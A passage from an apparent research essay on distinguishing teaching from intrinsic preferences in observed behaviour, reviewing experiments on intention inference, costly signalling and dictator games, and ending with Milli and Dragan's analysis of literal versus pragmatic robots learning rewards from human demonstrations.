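People sometimes give that second explanation. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, showed people a cartoon character called Tim, who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again and slid to the other side. For 26 viewers, the scene contained balls and boxes, and Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by color. All 26 said this was his intention. Another 102 viewers saw the same movements in an empty scene. Of these, 50 said Tim's intention was the movement itself, with answers such as "to jump and roll around". Thirty-three viewers suggested an external goal that they couldn't see, such as reaching something high up, and seven of them also named the movement.

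Viewers' explanations predicted what they expected Tim to do next, which suggests that those who named the movement were not just describing the film for lack of a better answer. Among viewers who watched the empty scene and named only the movement, 84 percent of responses fitted an expectation that he would continue the pattern. Among those who watched the same scene but named only an external goal, the figure was 58 percent, close to chance. In another experiment, Tim was asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path, and none of the 30 viewers said that he intended the movement.

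Schachner and Carey use Bayes' rule to explain why people resort to this explanation only when others fail. Suppose a computer prints either even numbers or powers of two, and it prints 16 and 64. Both rules fit, but powers of two is the better guess, because a computer printing even numbers could have printed many other numbers. Wanting simply to move is like the even-number rule, since it is consistent with anything Tim might do. A liking for grass predicts specifically that he will cross grass, so an observer who thinks of it should favor it over a general wish to move.

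Repetition made the anthropologist look more communicative, but it did not have the same effect on how many people saw movement as Tim's goal. Tim held a star and jumped toward a box with a star on it. When he only moved toward the box, none of the 30 viewers named the movement as his goal. When he also jumped away, 10 of 30 did. With more trips back and forth, the counts were 12, 13 and 10 out of 30. Repetition may be better evidence of a message than of movement for its own sake, but participants in the two sets of experiments answered different questions about different films.

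Schachner and Carey's categories also make it hard to compare the two explanations. Some viewers thought Tim wanted "to display the star he was holding" or to make people notice it. Those are messages, but the researchers counted them as external goals, along with putting the star in the box. Another category combined bouncing to entertain oneself, which means liking the bouncing, with bouncing to entertain others, which requires an audience.

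### Adding someone to watch

The anthropologist had a helicopter overhead, while nobody in the film was watching Tim. That difference could explain why people saw a message in her movements but often saw Tim's as ends in themselves. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* reports a follow-up experiment that tested this. It first reproduced Schachner and Carey's result, then added an observer to the scene. With the observer there, people again explained the movement as communication.

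Of the experiments described here, this one most directly tests how people choose between the two explanations. The movement fits both a wish to communicate and a wish to make that movement, and people change their answer when someone is there to see it. An ideal observer would also consider teaching more likely when someone is watching. But someone who likes grass may just be walking with a friend, and people would misread her if they treated an audience as proof of teaching.

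The experiment can't show whether people make this mistake, because a cartoon character has no real intention to check their answers against. The researchers who draw the scene decide only what the viewers see.

### A message with a physical goal inside it

Teachers often do something useful and show something at the same time. A carpenter who hammers a nail in front of an apprentice may want both to fix the board and to show how to hold the hammer. As the researchers acknowledge, the island experiments treated physical and communicative goals as mutually exclusive, which ruled out cases like the carpenter's.

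Gong and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of goal compete. If they do, a movement should look more communicative the less it seems to have a physical purpose. Alternatively, people may need to recognize the physical action to understand the message. For example, a driver on the phone might twist an imaginary knob to ask a passenger to turn down the music. The passenger will understand only if he recognizes the action the driver is miming.

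Thirty students watched one-second clips of a woman at a table making movements such as drinking from a mug. She made the same movement with the object in her hand, with the object within reach but unused, or with no object. Each student saw every action once, rated how communicative each clip was on a scale from 1 to 7, and described what the woman was doing.

| Where the object was | Average rating | Descriptions that named the right action |
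|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| Within reach but unused | 5.29 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.87 | 42% |

Students rated the clips without an object as the least communicative. Those clips would have had the highest ratings if people inferred a message simply by ruling out a physical goal. Students who saw some physical purpose in a clip also rated it about 1.5 points higher than those who saw none. Gong and colleagues conclude that a movement looks most communicative when people can tell what it would normally achieve and see that it isn't achieving it.

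This conclusion is less certain because Gong and colleagues deliberately let the students decide what "communicative" meant in the rating question. One student might have taken it to mean that the woman was trying to tell someone something, and another that the clip made clear what she was doing. With the second meaning, the clips without an object would get low ratings just because they were hard to understand, and those low ratings are the evidence against competition between the two goals. Clarity can't explain why the clips of real use, which were the clearest, got lower ratings than those with an unused object, but we would expect that difference if the goals competed.

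The results also needn't contradict the island experiments or the hand-movement videos, where participants expected unfamiliar signals with an established meaning. Such a signal can be unlike any other movement, whereas an improvised mime has to resemble the action it stands for. A rare movement may therefore help people recognize that there is a message without helping them much to work out what it means.

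People who teach by actually doing something face a different difficulty, because someone who drinks from a mug to show that the water is safe makes the same movement as someone who is thirsty. In these clips, people rated real use near the middle of the scale. A teacher who wants others to notice that she is teaching may also need to do something else, such as look at the learner.

### Knowing that an action is meant for you

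In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely studied how being addressed affects what infants learn from an odd action. They showed 69 infants aged 14 months a woman who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. In some demonstrations, she held a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, which gave her a reason to use her head. In others, her hands lay free on the table. An earlier study had found that 69 percent of infants copied the head touch when her hands were free and 21 percent when they were occupied.

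Király and colleagues added a comparison between infants whom the woman addressed and infants whom she ignored. She called some infants by name and made eye contact between the demonstrations. The others watched from a play area while she acted as if they weren't there. Among the infants she addressed, more copied the head touch if her hands had been free than if they hadn't (p = 0.018). Among those she ignored, whether her hands were free made no clear difference (p = 0.489). The effect of her hands being free differed significantly between the two situations (p = 0.012).

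All the infants used their hands first, so those who also tried their heads already knew an easier way. Few of them copied the exact movement. Of the 28 who attempted a head touch, only three began with their forehead, and ten began with their mouth. The infants who tried their heads seem to have learned that one should touch this lamp with one's head.

According to Király and colleagues, infants who are addressed expect to learn something useful, so they accept an inefficient action as information about the lamp. An observer learns about the world from a message, but only about the person from a liking. The experiment doesn't show that the infants whom the woman ignored thought she enjoyed touching lamps with her head, since they may have had no view about why she did it.

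Being addressed isn't enough to make infants copy an odd movement. In another experiment, the woman addressed the infants but stopped about two centimeters above the lamp, which stayed dark. Far fewer infants then copied her. Király and colleagues think infants need to see a result before they can understand the movement as a way of achieving something. The drop in copying doesn't fit easily with Schachner and Carey's suggestion that children copy a movement more exactly when they think the movement is the goal. They cite a study in which infants reproduced a toy mouse's hops more often when it had no house to reach. Bending toward a lamp without lighting it also achieves nothing, but the infants mostly didn't copy it.

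With adults, researchers can say outright that someone is communicating. Ho and colleagues showed new participants the 464 routes that people had taken in the colored-tile task and asked them which colors were safe. They told only some of these observers that the demonstrator was intentionally communicating. Being told this multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 1.14, while seeing a route from someone who had actually been asked to show the colors multiplied them by about 1.5. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80 percent of the time, the first factor would raise accuracy to about 82 percent and the second to about 86 percent.

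Telling observers that the demonstrator intended to communicate raised their confidence by 3.57 points, about as much as better demonstrations did (3.34 points). But it improved their accuracy much less than better demonstrations did. There was no clear sign that these effects depended on whether the demonstrator really was communicating (p = 0.52 for accuracy and 0.51 for confidence). Observers who wrongly believe that someone is teaching them may therefore gain as much confidence as those who are right.

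Recognizing that a message exists and working out what it says are separate tasks. In a game studied by Buidze and colleagues, receivers already knew that the sender's path was meant to reveal the receiver's target. When the sender left the direct route to step onto that target and then continued to her own, receivers found theirs 87 percent of the time in one sample and 88 percent in the other. These figures measure how well people interpret a detour they know is meant for them, but not how well they recognize that a detour is a message.

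### Personal habits and shared detours

The island experiments compared every path with the shortest one, but some people habitually take longer routes or move with more flourish than others. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose that observers judge efficiency relative to how a particular person usually moves. In their first experiment, people quickly learned someone's quirks and discounted them when inferring the person's goal. In their second, participants explained extra movements in their own words. Whether their explanations referred to goals depended on how efficient the movements were for that person, not on how efficient the path was objectively.

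This is a sensible way to treat a limp or a swagger. It could mislead observers about detours, although the experiments didn't test them. If someone crosses grass on every walk, observers may see it as her usual way of walking and stop asking what she gets out of it, even though crossing grass both when alone and with anyone else is good evidence that she likes it. Observers might similarly mistake a teacher who demonstrates every day for someone with an odd walk. A detour will stand out much more if a woman who otherwise always takes the shortest route steps onto the grass once, while her son is watching.

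Another person's behavior can also suggest an explanation other than teaching or liking. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, Bas and Mascaro (2023) showed 32 infants aged 15 months two characters moving through mazes. One took the shortest route, while the other took a needlessly long one. A third character either followed both along their routes or just watched, and later approached one of them.

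When the third character had only watched, infants looked longer if it approached the inefficient character (17.5 seconds) than if it approached the efficient one (10.1 seconds), which suggests that the infants expected it to prefer the efficient character. When it had followed both routes, the result reversed, with 14.0 seconds for the inefficient character and 21.4 for the efficient one. Bas and Mascaro argue that sharing an inefficient route is stronger evidence of a social bond, because two people are unlikely to take the same pointless detour by chance but can independently choose the shortest route.

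If a mother crosses the grass and her son follows, an observer might conclude that they are close, or that he wants to be like her. He may have learned that grass is allowed, but his following her doesn't prove that she meant to teach him, or show that either of them enjoys walking on grass.

### Checking people's answers against the truth

To find out how well people distinguish teaching from liking, researchers would have to offer observers both explanations and know which one was correct. None of the experiments described so far did both. Ho and colleagues knew which demonstrators had been asked to teach, but their observers judged the colors rather than the demonstrators' reasons. In the films of the anthropologist and Tim, there was no real intention for observers to identify.

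In *Guiding Inference*, Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023) asked 80 people to move across a grid to one of three fruits. Some only had to reach their fruit, while others also had to make it easy for a future observer to guess which fruit they were heading for. Overall, 94 percent of the paths were as short as possible. People who wanted to inform an observer usually chose a short path that ruled out the other fruits early.

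Another 41 people watched 24 of these efficient paths. They rated each one from 0 (sure that the player was only collecting fruit) to 1 (sure that the player was also signaling). The average ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with how often each path had come from someone in the signaling group. People can therefore detect some signaling even when there is no detour. The correlation doesn't measure how often individual judgments were right, and a path that only one person had taken could count as purely signaling. Royka and colleagues also told the observers that some players were signaling, and the scale gave them no way to indicate that a player simply liked the route.

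The colored-tile task could offer that choice with just one more group. Alongside people who teach a partner and people who just cross the grid, researchers could recruit people who secretly earn points for every orange tile. New observers would then say which group each route came from. If the researchers set the points so that the collectors looped over orange tiles as the teachers do, observers couldn't tell those two groups apart by their routes. The observers' answers would then show whether people tend to assume teaching or liking when the behavior fits both equally well.

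## Rewards that imitate teaching under every test

The tests so far have mostly compared a teacher with someone who steadily likes grass. Some other motives can produce the same changes in behavior as teaching. Like a teacher, someone who wants to impress her companion stops taking the detour when he leaves. Someone who tires of grass crosses it less often on later walks, whether or not anyone has learned anything.

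### Wanting to look good

Suppose a walker is neutral about grass and doesn't care what her companion learns about the lawn, but wants him to think she is easygoing. He is undecided about whether she is easygoing or fussy, and assumes that grass is worth 0 to easygoing people and −2 to fussy ones. If she would give up 4.81 points to raise his belief that she is easygoing from 0 to 1, the arithmetic is the same as for the teacher. She therefore takes the original detour exactly as often as the teacher does, whether her companion is undecided, has already seen her do it, or isn't there.

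Economists have studied this kind of motive with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another player, who has no say. Many people give away exactly half. A private taste for fairness might explain that, but people give less when others can't trace the gift to them. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, therefore added a wish to look fair. Their dictator's payoff is

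$$U=F(1-x,\;m)+t\,G\!\left(x-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the share she gives away and $m$ is how fair the audience thinks she is. $F$ rises with the money she keeps and with her image. $G$ is highest at an equal split, and $t$ is how much she cares about fairness itself.

To test the model, Andreoni and Bernheim varied what an audience could infer from a gift. They recruited 120 students and gave each pair \$20 to split. One member of the pair, the dictator, chose the split, except when chance decided it instead. In one condition with 29 pairs, chance gave the recipient \$1 or \$19 with equal probability. Everyone in the room saw each pair's split at the end, but the others weren't told whether the dictator had chosen it. Dictators chose only when they knew their choice would count, so the possibility that chance had decided changed what others could infer from a gift but not how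 much money it transferred.

When chance never intervened, 69 percent of these dictators gave half and 3 percent gave \$1. When it intervened three times in four, 34 percent gave half and 48 percent gave \$1. In a second condition, with 30 pairs, chance gave the recipient either nothing or everything. Nobody gave \$1 there, so dictators had no particular fondness for that amount. Instead, more of them gave nothing as chance became more likely to intervene. Selfish dictators were hiding their choices by giving an amount that chance might have given. This hid their choices well. Given how dictators in the first condition behaved, if a recipient got \$1 when chance intervened three times in four, the probability that a person had chosen it was only 24 percent.

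A dictator with only a private taste for fairness would have given the same amount regardless of what others could infer, so the experiment separates concern for image from private taste. But it doesn't measure private taste, because chance never produced an equal split. The 34 percent who still gave half were therefore showing everyone that they had chosen to, and concern for image could still have motivated them.

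The experiment also does not show why dictators cared what others thought. One may have given \$1 to protect her reputation. Another may have cared about the recipient's beliefs for his sake, and given \$1 to spare him the thought that someone had shortchanged him. Andreoni and Bernheim saw no need, for their purposes, to distinguish caring about the audience's reaction in itself from caring about how people would treat the dictator later.

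The same design would work on the grass path. Suppose a steward stops three walkers in four and tosses a coin to decide their route, and companions can't see whether this has happened. They then learn little about the lawn or the walker from a detour. If the steward doesn't stop them, the teacher and the walker who wants to seem easygoing each take the detour with probability 0.326 instead of 0.731, while the grass lover still takes it with probability 0.731. A visible payment might have a similar effect, since *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* cites evidence that an audience makes people more likely to help others only if the help looks sincere, not if they could be doing it for a reward.

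### When the message is true

The dictators who gave \$1 were concealing something, which a teacher has no reason to do. But people can also build a good reputation by showing something true. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked why people pay to punish selfishness that hasn't harmed them. An act is a costly signal if people who have the quality it advertises tend to lose less by doing it, so that observers can learn about the quality from the act. In the researchers' model, trustworthy people lose less on balance by punishing, for instance because the victims are more likely to repay them.

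In the experiment, a participant called the Signaller could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person. Another participant, the Chooser, then decided how much money to send the Signaller. The researchers tripled that amount, and the Signaller decided how much to return. In 397 pairs, punishing was the Signaller's only way to influence the Chooser's opinion of them. Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 percentage points more.

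In another 393 pairs, the Signaller could also share money, which is a clearer sign of trustworthiness. Only 30 percent of these Signallers punished, compared with 41 percent in the first group. Choosers sent punishers just 4 percentage points more than they sent non-punishers, and punishers returned no more than non-punishers did. If Signallers punished simply because they enjoyed seeing selfish people lose money, the chance to share would have given them no obvious reason to punish less.

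This is good evidence that some of the punishment was meant to be seen, but it was also informative. Choosers were right to trust punishers when punishing was the only signal available. A Signaller who punished to help the Chooser decide whom to trust would therefore have behaved like one who punished to get more money. The two motives might lead to different behavior under competition, because people who want to be chosen have a reason to outdo their rivals. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports that people punished more, and especially helped more, when someone would see it, but that punishers did not compete. This is weak evidence against self-interest, since the same study found punishment to be an ambiguous signal, and few people would use an ambiguous signal to compete.

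Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, controlled more precisely what the audience could see. They invited American Democrats and Republicans to sign real petitions, such as one demanding that a police chief be fired, and offered them articles giving the other side. An evaluator from the same party then decided how much of 50 cents to give each participant. When the evaluator was strongly partisan and could see whether people had signed, signing rose from 19 to 30 percent among Democrats and from 15 to 25 percent among Republicans. When the evaluator could also see whether they had considered the other side, the share who opened an article rose from 41 to 49 percent among Democrats and from 15 to 28 percent among Republicans.

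People therefore adjusted the particular thing the audience could see. With weakly partisan evaluators, visibility increased signing less, from 19 to 23 percent in one case and from 22 to 27 percent in the other. Jordan and Kteily did not assign people to the two kinds of evaluator at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that a person who wants to look good responds to what her audience admires, rather than to what it doesn't know, as a teacher would.

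That difference suggests a test on the grass path with two companions. One is a stranger who has read the park rules and is 95 percent sure that grass is harmless. The other is an old friend who is 95 percent sure that the walker is easygoing but has never been to the park. The teacher takes the detour with probability 0.324 in front of the stranger and 0.731 in front of the friend. The walker who wants to seem easygoing does the reverse.

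Another option is to make the message unflattering. If the lawn is a bog, worth −2 to everyone, the teacher wants her companion to learn to avoid it, so she takes the detour across it with probability 0.007. The walker who wants to seem easygoing also dislikes the bog but crosses it with probability 0.269.

Both of these tests fail if she wants to seem helpful. She gains only when her companion learns something true about the lawn and gives her the credit, so she has the same reasons as the teacher to take the detour or skip it. To tell them apart, the observer has to let her teach without getting the credit, for instance by leaving footprints at dawn for strangers to find. Even that won't work if she wants to think of herself as helpful, because she would then have a reason to teach without credit.

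### Tiring of grass, or wanting a change

A liking for grass that wears off can exactly match the decline in the teacher's detours. Suppose a grass lover values her first crossing at 2 points, her second at 0.75 and her third at 0.16. She then takes three detours in a row as often as the teacher does. If the same decline applies to tiles within one walk, adding grass doesn't distinguish her from the teacher either. She takes a detour with three grass tiles and one extra step with probability 0.87, close to the teacher's 0.85.

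Waiting may help distinguish a walker who has had enough grass from one who is teaching, because people recover their appetites faster than they forget what they have learned. In one experiment in *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011), 106 people listened either to their favorite song nine times or to a mix of their three favorites. People enjoyed the mix more when the songs played back to back. With a one-minute break between songs, they enjoyed the single favorite more, and their enjoyment of it no longer fell significantly over the nine plays. After a rest, a walker who has had enough grass should therefore cross it again, even with the same companion, while a teacher should do so only if her companion has forgotten the lesson.

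It is less clear how long the observer should wait. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that rewards of all kinds lose their power with repetition, the same way people stop noticing a ticking clock. Animals will work to turn on a light, which can't fill them up as food does, yet their efforts still decline markedly within a session. Responses usually recover after a break, but some of the decline can last for days or weeks.

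Habituation also weakens the test with a new learner. When a response has faded through habituation, something new and unrelated can revive it. The grass lover may therefore start crossing again because a new companion has refreshed her interest in the walk. The observer can check this by also bringing a newcomer who already knows the rule. If the detour returns only for newcomers who don't know the rule, novelty is a poor explanation.

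A taste for variety raises a similar problem, since a walker may cross the grass just because she took the pavement last time. Ratner and Kahn (2002), in *The Impact of Private versus Public Consumption on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, found that people sometimes choose more variety in public because they expect others to approve of it. A walker with this motive would take fewer detours when alone, as a teacher would. But she should also switch between two paved paths, even though this would not teach anyone about the grass.

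### Teaching with nobody there

A habitual teacher causes the opposite mistake. If she always acts as if an undecided learner might be watching, she takes the detour with probability 0.731, whether or not she is alone and however often her real companions have seen it. She therefore looks like a grass lover in every test that changes the audience or repeats the walk.

Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, suggest why someone might develop such a habit. Reputation is at stake in most social interactions, and working out whether a given moment is an exception takes effort and can make a person look calculating. It may be easier to assume that reputation always matters. They tested this with 6,076 people who played anonymously and would not meet again. Participants could punish someone who refused to share by paying 5 cents to take 15 cents from them. Among participants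 who had no chance to share money themselves, 32 percent punished, compared with 27 percent of those who did have the chance, although neither group had anyone to impress.

Someone might also hold back from punishing after refusing to share because it would feel hypocritical. Jordan and Rand found some evidence that this wasn't the whole explanation. Their result suggests that private behavior can still depend on how it would have looked to others. The observer can use this on the grass path by putting up a sign that says walking on the grass is allowed, then watching what the walker does when alone. A habitual teacher who expects any onlooker to have read the sign now takes the detour with probability 0.324, while a grass lover still takes it with probability 0.731. The difference may be much smaller with real people. An experimenter needs about 1,300 people in each group to reliably detect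 a drop from 32 to 27 percent.

Adding both grass and steps identifies her as it does any other teacher, but only if her habit includes weighing the lesson against the effort. If she just crosses any lawn she sees, the observer might do better to ask her to stop and think before she sets out. In Jordan and Rand's anonymous punishment experiments, the chance to share had a larger effect on people who tended not to deliberate, as we would expect if a habit were responsible.

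### Liking and teaching at once

Someone can also have both motives, like the walker who values grass at +1 and has κ = 2.40. In front of an undecided learner, she takes the original detour as often as the teacher does. When alone, she takes it half the time. Comparing the two situations reveals both motives.

A teacher who is neutral about grass but thinks there is an even chance that someone is at the window also takes the detour half the time when alone. The observer can distinguish this suspicious teacher from the walker with both motives by adding grass to these private walks. With three grass tiles and one extra step, the walker with both motives takes the detour with probability 0.88 and the suspicious teacher with probability 0.59.

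The table compares all these walkers. Each takes the original detour with probability 0.73 on a first walk with an undecided companion. The second-walk columns assume that she took the detour on the first walk. In the column where the companion knows the rule, he is 95 percent sure that grass is harmless but doesn't know the walker. Figures in bold match the teacher's.

| Walker | Alone | Companion knows the rule | Second walk, same companion | Second walk, new companion | Three grass tiles, five extra steps | What separates her from the teacher |
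|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.07 | |
| Grass lover | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | **0.73** | 0.73 | Walks alone |
| Wants to seem easygoing | **0.27** | 0.73 | **0.44** | **0.73** | **0.07** | A companion who knows the rule but not her |
| Wants to seem helpful | **0.27** | **0.32** | **0.44** | **0.73** | **0.07** | A chance to teach without getting the credit |
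| Tires of grass | 0.73 | 0.73 | **0.44** | 0.44 | 0.11 | A first walk alone, or a new companion |
| Always imagines an undecided learner | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | **0.73** | **0.07** | Walks alone, with more grass and steps to rule out a grass lover |
| Likes grass and teaches | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 | **0.73** | 0.31 | Walks alone and walks in company |

No single column is enough to tell all the walkers apart. Four of the six rivals clearly differ from the teacher when they walk alone, but the two who want to make an impression do not. An observer who relies only on the first four columns also can't tell the person who always imagines a learner from the grass lover.

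### The exact limit

An observer with enough patience could keep adding tests to the table, but someone could always propose another reward that passes them. As on the original path, a literal demonstrator can match the teacher by valuing each history at the teacher's total for it. To match her in every test, she needs a fuller history $h$, which also records who was watching and what she thought they believed at each moment. Her reward for it is then

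$$R'(h)=V(h)$$

where $V(h)$ is the teacher's total, belief bonus included. The two must also have the same noise and the same expectations about what will happen. If the observer changes the path, the audience or the number of repetitions, both totals change by the same amount. Every teacher therefore has a behavioral twin, and no amount of choice data can tell them apart.

Whether an observer can distinguish teaching from a different reward depends on which rewards the observer considers. If a reward can depend only on tiles and steps, and each tile is worth the same as the last, adding grass separates liking from teaching. If it can also depend on the walker's own past, a liking that wears off can imitate the teacher on the longer paths, but it doesn't explain why she stops when her companion leaves. If it can depend on what observers believe about her but not on what they believe about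 the lawn, a stranger who knows the rules still provides a test. If it can depend on any belief an observer might hold, no test can separate the two explanations, so the observer has to assume something about which rewards people have.

She would be wrong to exclude rewards that depend on other people's beliefs as contrived, because economists already use them. Andreoni and Bernheim relate their model to "psychological games", in which players care about what others believe, and their dictators' gifts would be hard to explain without such rewards. Ho and colleagues use a model of teaching that treats the wish to change a learner's beliefs as a utility, just like the wish to catch a fish. So the teacher and her twin may be one person described in two ways.

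### Does a real difference remain?

One way to answer is to ask which rewards a learner should adopt. The teacher and her twin both value the grass itself at 0 and gain points only from his belief. He should leave those points out when he decides how to walk, whether he calls them a teaching bonus or part of her reward, because they concern what he learns and not the grass. He then takes the detour with probability 0.269 in either case. He should, however, keep the grass lover's +2 if he is choosing a route for her. On this view, the teacher and her twin don't differ in any way that matters to him, but both differ from the grass lover.

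The same behavior can call for very different help depending on whether the observer attributes it to what the person enjoys or to how the person plans. Shah and colleagues describe a student who works late into the night on a paper but still misses the deadline. An assistant that attributed the late nights to enjoyment rather than poor planning might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

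The best objection is that behavior doesn't show which parts of a reward the learner should leave out. Ignoring the belief bonus works when the lesson is about grass, because the lesson and the wish to teach it are easy to separate, but it is much less convincing when the lesson is how to treat people. A child who sees her mother correct a shop assistant's mistaken impression should probably come to care about what other people believe. If a player in a dictator game gives away half the money only to look fair, a learner who removes the concern for image will keep all of it, although the giving may be the part most worth copying. To decide what to adopt, the learner needs a view about which rewards are worth having, and he can't get this from the demonstrations.

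Others would say the difference lies in the demonstrator's mind. The teacher steps onto the grass because she intends her companion to learn something, and that is true even if an observer couldn't infer it from any route she takes. The observer could ask her. Andreoni and Bernheim gave their participants a questionnaire after the game, and the motives people reported matched their choices as the theory predicted.

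But people don't always know why they act. In anonymous experiments with 8,440 participants, Jordan and Rand found that people reported more outrage at someone's selfishness when they had not had a chance to share money themselves. In three of the experiments, participants' beliefs about how much punishing would improve their reputation statistically accounted for 61 percent of this effect. The researchers measured outrage first, so reporting it may have influenced participants' answers about reputation. Still, outrage feels like a private reaction to what someone has done, so participants could have sincerely described it that way while leaving out part of the cause.

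A person can also know her motive and misreport it. The walker who wants to seem helpful will say that she was teaching, so a suitable reward could explain her statement as well as her path. Testimony is useful evidence if the observer can assume that people know their own motives and report them honestly. That assumption is reasonable for a friend who says she crossed the lawn to show someone the way. It is riskier for a player who has just given away half of her money in a dictator game, because her answer also affects her image.

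## What a wrong reading costs a learner

An observer who only wants to understand the walker can leave the question open while the evidence is evenly balanced, but a learner has to act. Suppose the walker sprains her ankle after taking the detour, and her companion offers to push her to the gate in a wheelchair. She still loses a point for each extra step, and he wants to take the route that is best for her. The detour is best if she likes grass, but the short route is best if she was only showing him that grass is allowed.

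### Two mistakes on the grass path

If he takes a teacher for a grass lover, he pushes her an extra step to reach grass she doesn't care about, and she loses 1 point on every trip. If he takes a grass lover for a teacher, he stays on the pavement, and she misses the 1 point that the detour would have given her. Let $p$ be the probability that she likes grass. On average, the detour earns her

$$p\times(+1)+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1$$

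and the short route earns her 0, so the detour pays only if $p$ exceeds 0.5. Seeing her take the original detour doesn't help him decide between the two explanations, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

If he knew the answer, he would take the detour only for a grass lover and earn her $p$ points per trip on average. Without knowing it, he earns her the larger of 0 and $2p-1$. Learning the answer is therefore worth the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ points per trip. At $p=0.5$ that is 0.5 points, or 5 points over ten trips. At $p=0.9$ it is only 0.1 points per trip.

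The two mistakes are equally bad only because of the numbers on this path. If the detour instead had three grass tiles and five extra steps, a grass lover would gain 1 point by taking it, but someone neutral would lose 5. The companion should then take it only if he is more than 83 percent sure that she likes grass.

### When the answer makes no difference

On other paths, the companion's best route is the same under both explanations. If the detour has one grass tile and three extra steps, even a grass lover loses a point by taking it, so he can stay on the pavement without knowing why she crossed the grass. If the shortest route runs over grass, he can take it, because neither a teacher of this kind nor a grass lover dislikes grass.

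*CLEAT* (2026) trains AI agents to decide when to ask a user for missing details, such as a travel date. It separates how much an answer reveals from how much it improves the decision. If the companion starts at $p=0.5$, a reliable answer gives him one bit of information on any path, but it is worth 0.5 points on the original path and nothing on the path with three extra steps. *CLEAT* also measures an answer's value to the agent as it currently acts, rather than to an ideal one. If the companion always avoids lawns because he thinks the wheels will sink, her answer is worth nothing on the original path either.

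### Is it safer to assume that people are teaching?

A robot that learns from many people needs a default assumption about whether they are teaching it. Milli and Dragan asked which assumption does less harm when it is wrong. They analyzed the four pairings of a literal or teaching human with a literal or pragmatic robot. A pragmatic robot interprets every human as a teacher. The human and the robot share a payoff $U$, such as how often the robot infers the right reward or how well it acts afterwards.

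The literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal human. The teacher does at least as well with that robot as a literal human does, and the pragmatic robot responds as well as possible to the teacher. Let $U_{TP}$ be the payoff when a teacher (T) meets a pragmatic robot (P), and let L stand for a literal human in the first position or a literal robot in the second. Then

$$U_{TP}\ge U_{TL}\ge U_{LL}\ge U_{LP}$$

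The proof takes three lines, one for each inequality:

- The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, so swapping it for the literal robot can't help.
- With the literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a literal human.
- The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so swapping it for the pragmatic robot can't help.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human.

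The grass path shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a robot watches someone walk to the gate once and gives equal chances to grass being worth 0 or −2. It then has to choose a route on her behalf somewhere else, either across two grass tiles or over pavement that takes three extra steps. Compared with the pavement, crossing earns 3 points if grass is harmless and loses 1 if it isn't. The teacher still has κ = 4.81, and if grass is worth −2 to her, she tries to show that instead. The average payoffs from the robot's choice are:

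| | Human is teaching | Human is literal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.09 | 0.38 |

The difference comes from how the robots interpret the short route. After seeing it, the literal robot still gives grass a 43 percent chance of being harmless, enough to make crossing worthwhile. The pragmatic robot assumes a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were harmless, so it lowers the chance to 21 percent and stays on the pavement. But a literal walker who is neutral about grass takes the short route 73 percent of the time, and the pragmatic robot then avoids grass unnecessarily. The pragmatic robot would do better than the literal one on average only if more than 87 percent of people were teaching.

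Milli and Dragan's proof allows the human to be irrational in many ways, as long as teaching doesn't lower the payoff. The condition on the robot is stricter. It must respond perfectly to the kind of human it assumes, which in practice requires an accurate model of how literal people or teachers behave. The assumption about the human can also fail if teaching takes too much effort. The literal robot in the table crosses the grass whatever it sees, so a teacher who takes a detour to inform it wastes her effort. If the payoff included her own walk, teaching would lower it from 0.79 to 0.62. The second inequality would then be false, although the literal robot with a teacher would still do much better than the reverse pairing.

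### Real people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the colored-tile data that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot watched people's routes and guessed which of the eight reward functions was true. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the Do group than the literal robot did with the Show group, who had been asked to teach. With the Show group, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot, although the pragmatic robot should have done best there. That difference was not statistically significant.

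When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did outperform the literal robot. Real teachers must therefore depart from the model in ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more than the literal one. One reason may be that some of them weren't teaching, since the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the Show group. In a simulation where 70 percent taught and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

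Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which people switch between teaching and acting literally from one move to the next. An equal mixture of the two fit the Show group as a whole best, but individuals varied widely. Even a mixture with only 1 percent of one kind of behavior fit far better than either pure model, presumably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the moves people made.

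These mixtures explain only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90 percent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Giving the pragmatic robot the better-fitting mixed model did not make it more accurate, and neither did estimating how pedagogic each person was. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is more robust to those too.

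### Better predictions and worse inferences

It may seem odd that a better model of people didn't help the robot. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an abstract example of nine observations. We can think of them as nine people choosing between a road, a grass verge and a lawn:

| | Road | Verge | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes grass (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't mind grass (6 people) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

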